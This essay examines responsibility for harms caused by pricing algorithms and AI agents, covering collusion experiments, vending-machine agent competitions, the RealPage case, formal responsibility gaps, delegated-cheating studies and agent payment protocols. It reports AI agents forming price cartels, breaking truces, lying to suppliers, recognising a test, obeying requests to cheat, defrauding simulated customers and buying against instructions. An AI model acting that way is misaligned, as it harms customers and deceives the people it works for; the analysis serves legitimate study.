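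The simulation is weaker evidence about real shops, because the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change an hour, that would take 97 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Real sellers do use pricing software: Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. But firms rarely disclose how their programs work, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone.

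### Language models that need less practice

Language models can reach high prices much faster than pricing programs that start with an empty table. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four models set prices for 200 periods in simulated markets with four sellers. The models were the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT, and they could not communicate. When every seller used Claude, or every seller used Gemini, the market reached 72% to 79% of the monopoly rent, the extra profit available from pricing as one firm. When every seller used DeepSeek, it reached 24%.

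Sellers in the GPT markets earned none of this extra profit, but their buyers were not better off. Prices drifted above the monopoly level, beyond which raising the price loses so many customers that profit falls. A measure based on profit can therefore show no collusion in a market where buyers are paying the most.

Lee found that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion between sellers. Gemini started with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Including Claude made markets less collusive, because it started with lower prices and followed its rivals down. DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, so the models that raised prices did not gain the most from doing so.

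A shop that switches to Gemini may raise the prices its rivals' customers pay, and its rivals may collect most of the extra money. The shop's owner chooses her own model, but she probably doesn't know what her rivals use or how the models will affect one another. She can learn something about this by testing her software against other models before deploying it. A large retailer or a company that sells pricing software has little excuse for skipping such tests, now that the risk is well known.

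Even if such a firm deserves blame, its customers may get nothing back. Calvano and colleagues point out that American competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and the firms here made none.

### Cartels between vending machines

Agents that can write to each other sometimes do make agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on simulated businesses, runs a competition in which each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the version without rivals, an agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the competition, agents also have to decide how to respond to each other's prices.

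In July 2026, Andon Labs set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reece (2026), summarising a news report, says that Sol persuaded the others to form a cartel. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to try to take their customers.

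Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. The agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply, and no one intervened.

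Futurism reported in February that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had also formed a cartel. In June, Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games between these three newer models, with no collusion in any of them. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, so it had not become honest in general. But its refusals to collude show that an agent can pursue profit without joining a cartel, which makes it harder for a firm to claim that its agent's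 collusion was unavoidable.

Simulations may not predict what agents do in real markets. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested, remembered details from the paper about the test, and suspected that customers' complaints were exam questions. An agent that believes its customers are imaginary might collude because it thinks no one will be hurt, or refuse to because it thinks someone is watching.

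Agreements between agents are easier to prevent than collusion without communication. A firm can stop its agent from writing to competitors, or have software block any message that mentions prices. A firm that lets its agent discuss prices freely, with nobody reading the messages, still has control and should know the risk. It would be odd if a firm were bound by a sale its agent made but could avoid responsibility for a cartel its agent joined, though competition law may require more evidence of what people at the firm knew.

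### RealPage: landlords who shared a program

In the RealPage case, people chose the arrangement that allegedly raised prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that landlords who should have been competing for tenants gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to align their rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* adds that some features were designed to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

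Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) calls the Justice Department's case against RealPage one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software. The case, which Rico (2025) describes as a yearlong lawsuit, was settled in November 2025, so the court never had to decide whether the arrangement was illegal. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' shared, non-public data to recommend rents, and to stop surveying the market to collect such data. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor for three years and agreed to help the department in its case against property managers. The law firm Reed Smith says the settlement lasts seven years but could end after four.

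A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). By July the court had also issued a final judgment against the landlord LivCor, again by consent, as reported in *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026).

Abigail Slater, who led the department's antitrust division, considered the settlement's relief as good as any the department would get. But a law firm's commentary, Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. The settlement addresses the main allegation by stopping RealPage from pooling its customers' confidential data. However, it would not apply to two landlords whose separate programs had each learned from advertised rents that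 undercutting is unprofitable.

If the allegations were true, many people were to blame. RealPage chose to combine competitors' data, and the landlords chose to supply it and use the recommendations. Yet each landlord could say, perhaps truthfully, that rents would have been just as high without her participation. This is the problem of many hands, which also arose with the Therac-25 radiation machine. RealPage's software complicates the problem further because a landlord may not know which competitors' data went into the rent it recommends.

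### When no one could have prevented the harm

A formal definition helps separate cases in which many people share responsibility from cases in which no one is responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a party as responsible for an outcome that occurred if the party had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome occurred and no party had such a strategy. This definition of responsibility is a strong version of the control condition. It leaves out knowledge and fault, so a party can be responsible in this sense without being to blame.

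Suppose a town has two shops that sell the same bicycle helmet, and each can charge $40 or $60. Customers go to the cheaper shop, so they overpay only if both charge $60. If both do, each shop is responsible because it could have prevented the harm by charging $40. There is no responsibility gap, and neither shop can excuse itself by blaming the other.

Now suppose that one shop sells bicycle frames for $200 or $300, and the other sells the only wheels that fit them, for $100 or $200. A customer has $350 and needs both. She can't afford the bicycle if either shop charges its high price, so if the shops set their prices at the same time, neither can guarantee that she can afford it. Responsibility changes if the wheel shop sees the price of the frame before setting its own.

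| Frame | Wheels | Total | Responsible if prices are set at the same time | Responsible if the frame shop goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | $300 | No harm | No harm |
| $300 | $100 | $400 | No one | No one |
| $200 | $200 | $400 | No one | Wheel shop |
| $300 | $200 | $500 | No one | No one |

The definition is too lenient on the frame shop in the second row. The wheels were cheap, so the customer could have bought the bicycle if the frame had been cheap too. Clearing the frame shop because the wheel shop might have charged more seems perverse. Under a weaker test, a party is responsible if the harm would not have occurred had that party acted differently and everyone else done what they actually did. By that test, the frame shop is responsible in the second row and the wheel shop in the third. A gap remains only when both prices are high, because neither shop could then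 have made the bicycle affordable by changing its own price.

Even that gap closes if responsibility depends on whether a party failed to take the action most likely to prevent the outcome, an approach that Jiang and Naumov attribute to other researchers, including Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Both shops failed to do so, since each could have charged less. So a formal gap may depend more on the test than on the people involved.

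Rival pricing programs resemble the helmet shops if the harm is that no buyer can find a low price. Any one firm could have prevented this by charging the competitive price, so every firm is responsible in the formal sense. But the products in Calvano and colleagues' market differed, so some buyers would stay with the more expensive brand. If the harm is that *anyone* pays too much, a single high price is enough to cause it, as with the frames and wheels, and a gap can appear. The definition doesn't show that a firm did wrong in either case, because firms normally have no duty to undercut their rivals.

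### Responsibility for letting a gap arise

The frame shop seems more at fault if it sets its price first. It could have charged $200, which would have made the wheel shop responsible if the customer still could not afford the bicycle. Charging $300 instead left no one responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible for the harm itself.

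They illustrate it with a conference paper that no one reviewed. If the chair of the committee assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned no one, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for it. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, no one is responsible for that gap either, which creates a second-order gap. Similarly, a retailer can assign an employee to check the prices its software sets and authorize them to change those prices. If it assigns no one, the retailer is responsible for the fact that nobody could step in. The automatic reply to agents' reports in Andon Labs' simulation would be this kind of failure in a real company.

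Second-order responsibility can also single out one party from a group. Suppose the customer also needs brakes from a third shop, which sets its price last. The frame is cheap, but the wheels and brakes are both too expensive. The wheel shop could not be sure that the brake shop would keep its price down, and the bicycle was already unaffordable by the time the brake shop chose. Neither shop could have guaranteed an affordable bicycle alone, but they could have together. An account of group responsibility would therefore hold them responsible as a pair, which Jiang and Naumov warn may lead to a "circle of blame", with each shop blaming the other. Under their own account, the wheel shop has second-order responsibility because, if it had set a low price, the brake shop would have been responsible for any harm.

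Jiang and Naumov prove that when each of *n* parties acts once, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*. However, they also prove that checking whether a given order is enough gets harder as the order rises. (For order *d*, the problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which places it higher in a standard ranking of computational difficulty as *d* grows.)

The theorem offers limited reassurance about markets, because pricing programs may change their prices many times a day, so there is often no first mover. The method is also too lenient on the brake shop, which charged a high price just as the wheel shop did. Higher-order responsibility is more useful as a guide for designing systems. Road rules specify which driver must give way so that someone can always prevent a collision, and a firm can likewise decide in advance who must stop a bad price.

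Suppose ten landlords use a shared pricing program, and rents rise if at least six of them supply confidential data. All ten do. No single landlord could have prevented the rise, because the other nine would have been enough. Any five could have prevented it by refusing together, but there are 252 ways to choose five landlords from ten, and no obvious reason to blame one set rather than another. The company that runs the program, a role like RealPage's, could have prevented the rise alone by refusing to pool the data, so there is no responsibility gap once the company is counted among the parties.

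Each landlord can still deserve blame for joining a scheme she knew was meant to raise rents, even if her own data made no difference and she could not have stopped the scheme.

### Whether AI gaps are only a problem of many hands

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that responsibility gaps in AI reduce to one of two older problems, depending on how one understands AI's agency. If responsibility belongs to individuals, the gap is a case of the problem of many hands. The alternative is to stop focusing on individuals and accept that groups can be responsible agents.

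The RealPage case supports the reduction to many hands, since everything that allegedly went wrong can be described as the acts of people at RealPage and its customers. The reduction is less convincing when separate programs each learn to collude. Suppose each of the two headphone shops has a single owner, who wrote her own pricing program. The only two people involved are easy to find, but neither designed the price war, and they may not have known that their programs had learned to start one.

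A responsibility gap can arise even when only one person is involved. The owner of the only petrol station in a valley might write a pricing program that learns to double prices whenever a storm is about to close the road. If even a careful owner could not have foreseen this, no one is to blame, and the number of people involved is not the reason. A defender of Llorca Albareda could say that this is just an accident, with no gap to explain. That may be right, but it would not show that the gap is a problem of many hands.

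Group responsibility has a different weakness. A company can be a candidate for responsibility because it has procedures for making decisions, but the two headphone shops have no joint procedures, and competition law aims to stop them from setting prices together. Jiang and Naumov's definition requires only that a group's members could together have prevented the harm, so by that definition the shops are a responsible group. But the group has no one to explain its prices and no money of its own, so anyone who wanted an explanation or a refund would have to go to the individual owners.

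Much of the difficulty in commercial cases therefore comes from many hands, since developers, firms and customers all contribute. Other gaps arise because people don't know what a program has learned. An owner can often reduce that ignorance by testing her software, but she may find it convenient to ask for high profits without looking into how the program gets them.

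## Experiments on cheating through an agent

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to cheat when a machine can do it for them. In most of its 13 experiments, people could earn more by misreporting die rolls or income, either on their own or through an agent.

### Rules, examples and a dial

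In the first task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
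|---|---|---|
| The participant reported, with no program | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| The program followed rules saying what to report for each number | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| The program learned from one of three sets of example reports | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| The program followed a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

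In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they were honest at nearly the same rates as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had expected the examples and the dial to reduce honesty, but not the rules, because someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out, for instance, that a one should be reported as a six.

The figure of 15% may exaggerate how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random had a 14% chance of choosing it. Someone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But participants don't seem to have been careless in general, because about three quarters of them wrote rules that matched all six numbers, which random rules would almost never have done.

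Participants might also fairly say that an experimenter who offers a setting called "maximize profit" seems to permit its use. Likewise, a firm that gives its customers a setting that can increase profit only through cheating deserves some of the blame when they choose it.

### Agents that do as they are told

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The writers did not ask the language model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agent.

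Human agents carried out only about 40% of the requests for full cheating, which meant reporting ten sixes, even though they could earn a bonus by doing what the principal wanted. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

The second task was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. According to the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, human agents obeyed 26% of the requests to cheat fully, and machine agents obeyed 61%. Both kinds of agent refused outright in 35% of cases, declaring the whole income. Human agents often compromised by declaring part of it (39%), which machnes rarely did (4%).

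Köbis and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the models' instructions. The warning was either a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put it either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, any of the warnings made GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly honest. The other three models still mostly cheated unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, milder warnings in that position were enough, except for Llama.

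The researchers find this discouraging, because someone has to write a separate ban for each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat will not add one. But a firm's software could add the ban automatically, as the researchers' did. A company that runs a bicycle marketplace can easily foresee that sellers' agents may lie about damage, so it has little excuse for omitting that ban. But a company that sells a general-purpose agent cannot list every way of cheating in advance.

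All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave. Newer models may also improve unevenly. In Andon Labs' vending-machine games, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel but still lied to its suppliers.

In another experiment, principals saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A firm whose agents refuse to cheat could therefore lose business to one whose agents will cheat.

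### Profiting from a wrong nobody ordered

Köbis and colleagues explain their results by what they call the moral cost of cheating. People turn down profitable lies partly because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A participant who writes a rule turning ones into sixes has to face the fact that she is cheating, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. The researchers cite ride-sharing software that, to maximise profit, urged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares.

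This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers infer the moral burden from what participants did. They also asked about guilt and other feelings but could not find a clear interpretation of the answers.

A participant who set the dial toward profit is plainly to blame for the false reports, although the wrong is small, so the dial creates no responsibility gap. She never told the program to lie, and the program cannot be blamed, but she had control because she could have chosen accuracy. She also knew enough. The rolls were fixed, so she could not honestly earn more than 35 cents, and anyone who understood the task knew that a program set to pursue profit would misreport the rolls. Even on Zimmerman's demanding view, she needed to foresee only this kind of result, not which rolls the program would change.

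Vague goals are harder to judge in a market, where there are also honest ways to earn more. Suppose a seller tells her AI agent to get the best price it can for a bicycle, and the agent hides a weld in the frame. She may have an excuse if she had no reason to expect this, but not if she knew that the same agent had hidden a dent for her last month. Her instruction is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether she is to blame.

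A guilty seller can take advantage of this. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe how people hide their responsibility behind a process, much as criminals hide illegal cash among the takings of an honest business. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish courses on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning. The chair has the authority to do this but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach the courses. So the chair appoints a committee of people who already want to abolish them, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. A person launders her agency, on their definition, if five conditions hold:

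1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She ensures that something else, such as a committee or a program, plays a part in causing what happens there.
3. She suggests that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures her own part in causing what happens.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events she is responsible for.

Under the first condition, agency laundering cannot be a responsibility gap, because someone is responsible and the laundering only makes it look as though no one is. A participant who turned the dial to profit has met the first two conditions but has not yet misled anyone about her role. She would be laundering her agency if she answered a question about her 60 cents by saying that a neutral program had prepared the report.

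That reply would be a separate wrong from the cheating, because it withholds an explanation she owes. Agency laundering can be wrong even when the decision behind it is acceptable. A shop owner may be entitled to raise her prices by 10%, but if she sets that target herself and tells customers that an impartial algorithm chose the new prices, she misleads them about whom to ask for an explanation. This requires no change in the law, unlike "responsibility laundering", in which owners give their software legal personality.

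### Whom observers blame

Laundering responsibility through an AI agent works only if other people accept that the person behind it is less to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to read a short story about bank accounts being hacked and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In some versions a person gave the instructions and an AI system did the hacking, and in others they swapped roles.

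| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the person to hack | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed people more than AI for the same act. For example, they gave a person who hacked on orders a blame rating of 87, and an AI 47. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that the public will blame machines for everything.

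The first two rows are less reassuring, because the person's blame fell by 37 points when she gave the AI a goal instead of an order. That seems reasonable in the story, where her request to make money was innocent. But someone who expected the AI to hack, and worded her request the same way to protect herself, would look just as innocent. A vague goal can therefore protect a cheat from other people's blame as well as her own guilt.

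Participants also blamed the user less when the story involved more parties. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered blame ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. In another version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The blame rating for the user then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had made the same request.

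Different groups of people judged an imaginary crime in these experiments, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a disputed purchase. The last result is also a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of who is actually responsible, because describing a user's software as two components instead of one does not make her less guilty. The experiments show whom people are inclined to blame, and a company that knows this could describe its product to a jury as a long chain of parts.

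Making the software seem human may have a similar effect. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) summarises research by Minjoo Joo, who found that people blame an AI system more if they think it has a humanlike mind. Carro and Lagnado add that participants in Joo's study then held the people involved less accountable. This supports Véliz's worry about treating software as a moral agent. A firm that gives its AI sales agent a name and a friendly manner may escape some of its customers' anger, whether or not it intended to.

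People also seem readier to accept the excuse for themselves than for others. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) ran three studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that they, or a stranger, had $10 to share with another person and kept $8 after consulting an AI adviser. They rated that choice from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, a lot of praise).

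| What the adviser had said about keeping $8 | Average judgment of oneself | Average judgment of a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| It is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| It is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People treated the adviser's approval as an excuse only for themselves. When it approved, they judged themselves more mildly, but the stranger more harshly, than when it disapproved. When it disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly than the stranger. Since both had done exactly the same thing, at least one judgment in each case must be mistaken, which is another reason not to infer responsibility from what people say about it.

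Another study more closely resembles the goal dial. Participants imagined that they or a stranger had put a self-driving car in "Assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves only slightly less harshly than they judged the stranger (−32.6 against −36.0). So a person who chooses a risky setting may find it harder to excuse herself than one who follows bad advice. In all three studies, though, people judged wrongs they had only read about. Someone with real money or a reputation to lose might try harder to find an excuse.

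### Repairs that customers cannot check

Buyers are especially easy to cheat when they cannot judge what they need. A cyclist who hears a grinding noise may not know whether her bicycle needs oil or a new gearbox, or which she got. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with four sellers and four buyers that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

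Each buyer had a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems. An expensive repair cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10 minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

When there were no rules and the sellers had no stated goal, they always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one, at an average price of about 8. A buyer treated in this way would have a working bicycle only half the time, so her average result would be a loss of 3:

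0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3

The buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. The same happened when sellers were told to maximise their own earnings. Buyers took part only when sellers were told to maximise the two sides' combined earnings, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money.

Erlei and Meub then added a rule, which they call liability, that sellers must fix the problem. Every buyer now took part. At the average price of 8, a buyer gained 10 − 8 = 2, slightly more than she would have got by staying out. A seller that always chose the cheapest repair that worked would have an average cost of 4, so it would gain 8 − 4 = 4, twice as much as the buyer. Liability restored the market because it covered bad repairs, but it did not cover false bills, and sellers without a stated goal kept charging for expensive repairs they had not done.

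The simulation also made it impossible for sellers to break the liability rule, so no buyer had to notice a bad repair, prove it or go to court. Real customers would have to do all three, in the kind of market where cheating is hardest to detect.

A rule that let buyers see which repair they had received helped less. It stopped sellers from charging for one repair and doing another, and buyers came to the sellers that had no stated goal, but those sellers still planned to do the cheap repair on big problems.

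Without liability, repeating the game for 16 rounds brought most buyers back because prices fell, but it did not make the sellers honest. When buyers could not recognise individual sellers, selling agents with no stated goal gave inadequate repairs for nearly every big problem. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same game did so 73% of the time, but they overcharged more often than the agents did.

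Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised buyers' total earnings from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated goal, but reduced them from 160 to 55 when sellers were told to maximise their own earnings. The buyers' agents paid attention mostly to price and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them.

These results don't show that GPT-5.1 cheats customers by default. The sellers' instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", requested a strategy, and stated that there was no legal duty to solve the other player's problem. A model might reasonably treat this as a game in which cheating is allowed, and it might behave differently in a shop.

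The simulation better shows what the sellers' principals could control. Telling the sellers to care only about fairness between the two sides removed most of the inadequate repairs, though some sellers still sold expensive repairs for small problems. If one sentence in the instructions makes this much difference, a repair firm cannot claim it had no control over its agent's honesty. It should test several versions of the instructions before it lets the agent diagnose customers' bicycles.

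### Making vague goals costly

What the law requires a victim to prove may affect how clearly a firm instructs its agent and whether it checks what the agent does. Suppose a shop can earn an extra $10,000 if its agent deceives customers, but must pay $30,000 if a court finds that the owner ordered the deception. If she gives the order in writing, the chance of such a finding might be 50%. The expected penalty is then $15,000, so the deception would lose money on average. If she sets only a profit goal, the chance might drop to 10% and the expected penalty to $3,000. She then has a reason to keep her instructions vague and to avoid learning what the agent does.

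A rule that makes the shop pay for its agent's false statements, whatever the owner ordered, removes the advantage of giving a vague instruction. The penalty would then depend on whether customers discover the deception, which a vague instruction does not make less likely. The rule would sometimes make a careful owner pay too, so paying would not show that an owner was to blame.

To judge the owner's conduct, someone would need to know what she knew when she set the agent's goal. Köbis and colleagues note that people who delegate to machines may leave more evidence than those who delegate to other people. An owner can hint to an employee in conversation, but software can record every setting she chose and every complaint she opened. If the records show that she read three complaints about hidden damage and then moved the setting further towards profit, she will find it hard to claim that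 she did not know what her agent was doing.

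## ChatGPT Wallet: who should bear the loss from an authorised but wrong purchase

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay with a user's card. For now the user must approve every purchase, but OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents decide. An agent could then buy the wrong thing while acting within its permissions, and someone would have to bear the loss. Payment companies are starting to record what users allow their agents to do.

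### A security check for every purchase

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, available at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. Each approval creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy.

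The approval screen lets the user stop a wrong purchase before she loses money. The employee in Project Deal whose agent bought him a second snowboard would probably have refused it if he had seen such a screen. But the user's approval also counts against her if she later complains. That is fair for anything the screen showed clearly, such as the price, but less fair for a condition buried in the airline's fare rules.

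According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users eventually to leave purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. But Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

### Signed mandates, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol already allows purchases that no human approves individually. It relies on mandates, which people and agents sign digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who approved a document and that nobody has altered it since.

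Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy flights while she is asleep. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. They contain limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows her the limits, and she signs.
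3. The agent puts together an order, and the airline sends back a signed copy of it.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates, which cover this order and no other, and signs them with its own key.
5. The firm that holds her card details checks the closed payment mandate against her limits and releases a means of payment.
6. The airline checks the other closed mandate against her limits and against its own copy of the order, and takes the payment.
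7. The airline and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

If she is available, she signs the closed mandates herself, much as a Wallet user approves a purchase. In both cases ordinary code must do the checking, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that tried to exceed her spending limit, or to change the order after the airline had signed it, would fail at step 5 or 6.

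In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user and each firm saw, but the protocol does not specify how to decide it.

Linked records would help most when an agent had no permission to buy. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from her account, the agent provider's show her instruction, and the payment service's show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The retailer never saw the instruction not to buy, and may have accepted the order because she had given the agent access to her account weeks earlier.

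The article proposes that the provider turn such a request into limits other firms can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve these limits before the agent starts. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, but it would not expressly require records that connect one company's systems to another's.

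### What banks want and what their terms say

Banks are especially interested in such records because they see little of the transaction. A bank may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). In September 2026 six banks (ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest) published joint principles for purchases by agents, according to a Bank of America press release carried by Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority she granted, and what happened before and after payment.

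Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise. The bank thinks a human should approve money leaving an account. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. Albu adds that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which gives these banks a commercial motive for the restrictions too.

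Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses onto customers who give agents access to their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

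A bank has a good reason not to pay for every poor choice an agent makes, because it did not choose the agent and could not see the instructions. That doesn't mean the customer should bear the loss, because the firm that supplied the agent may have had far more control over the mistake than either the bank or the customer.

### A family trip on the wrong weekend

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family vacation for up to $5,000 (*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, 2026). The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the records could all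 be in order.

Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that payment systems can verify only authorization to spend. A mandate with a $5,000 limit lets the airline's software check that the flights cost less than that. If the mandate contains no dates, flights on any weekend will pass the check.

Better mandates would catch some of these mistakes. Wagman wants them to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts, and the cases in which the agent must check with her, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. AP2 lets people define new kinds of limits if they also specify how software should test them. Dates are easy to test, but "near the beach" has to be turned into a number of minutes, and "a relaxing week" would need another language model to interpret it, which could make the same mistake as the first.

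The greater difficulty is at the first step of the protocol, where the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate. If it misunderstands her, it may write the wrong weekend into the mandate she signs. Her signature then proves that she approved those dates, even though she was relying on the agent to get them right. A more detailed mandate can help her prevent a mistake if she reads it carefully, but otherwise it can make the mistake harder to undo.

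Existing protections are poorly suited to this loss. Wallet purchases keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, but the flights were not defective. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa would ask the same essential questions about agents' purchases as about any others, namely whether the consumer really intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. The airline did process the purchase correctly, but the user intended to buy a different trip, and it is unclear whether intending to buy a trip is enough to satisfy the first question.

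Banking law has a similar weakness. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers in the United States, limits what a consumer can lose through transfers she did not authorise. It gives much less protection to a consumer who authorised her agent to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, expects that rapid growth in payments by agents could expose further gaps in the Act.

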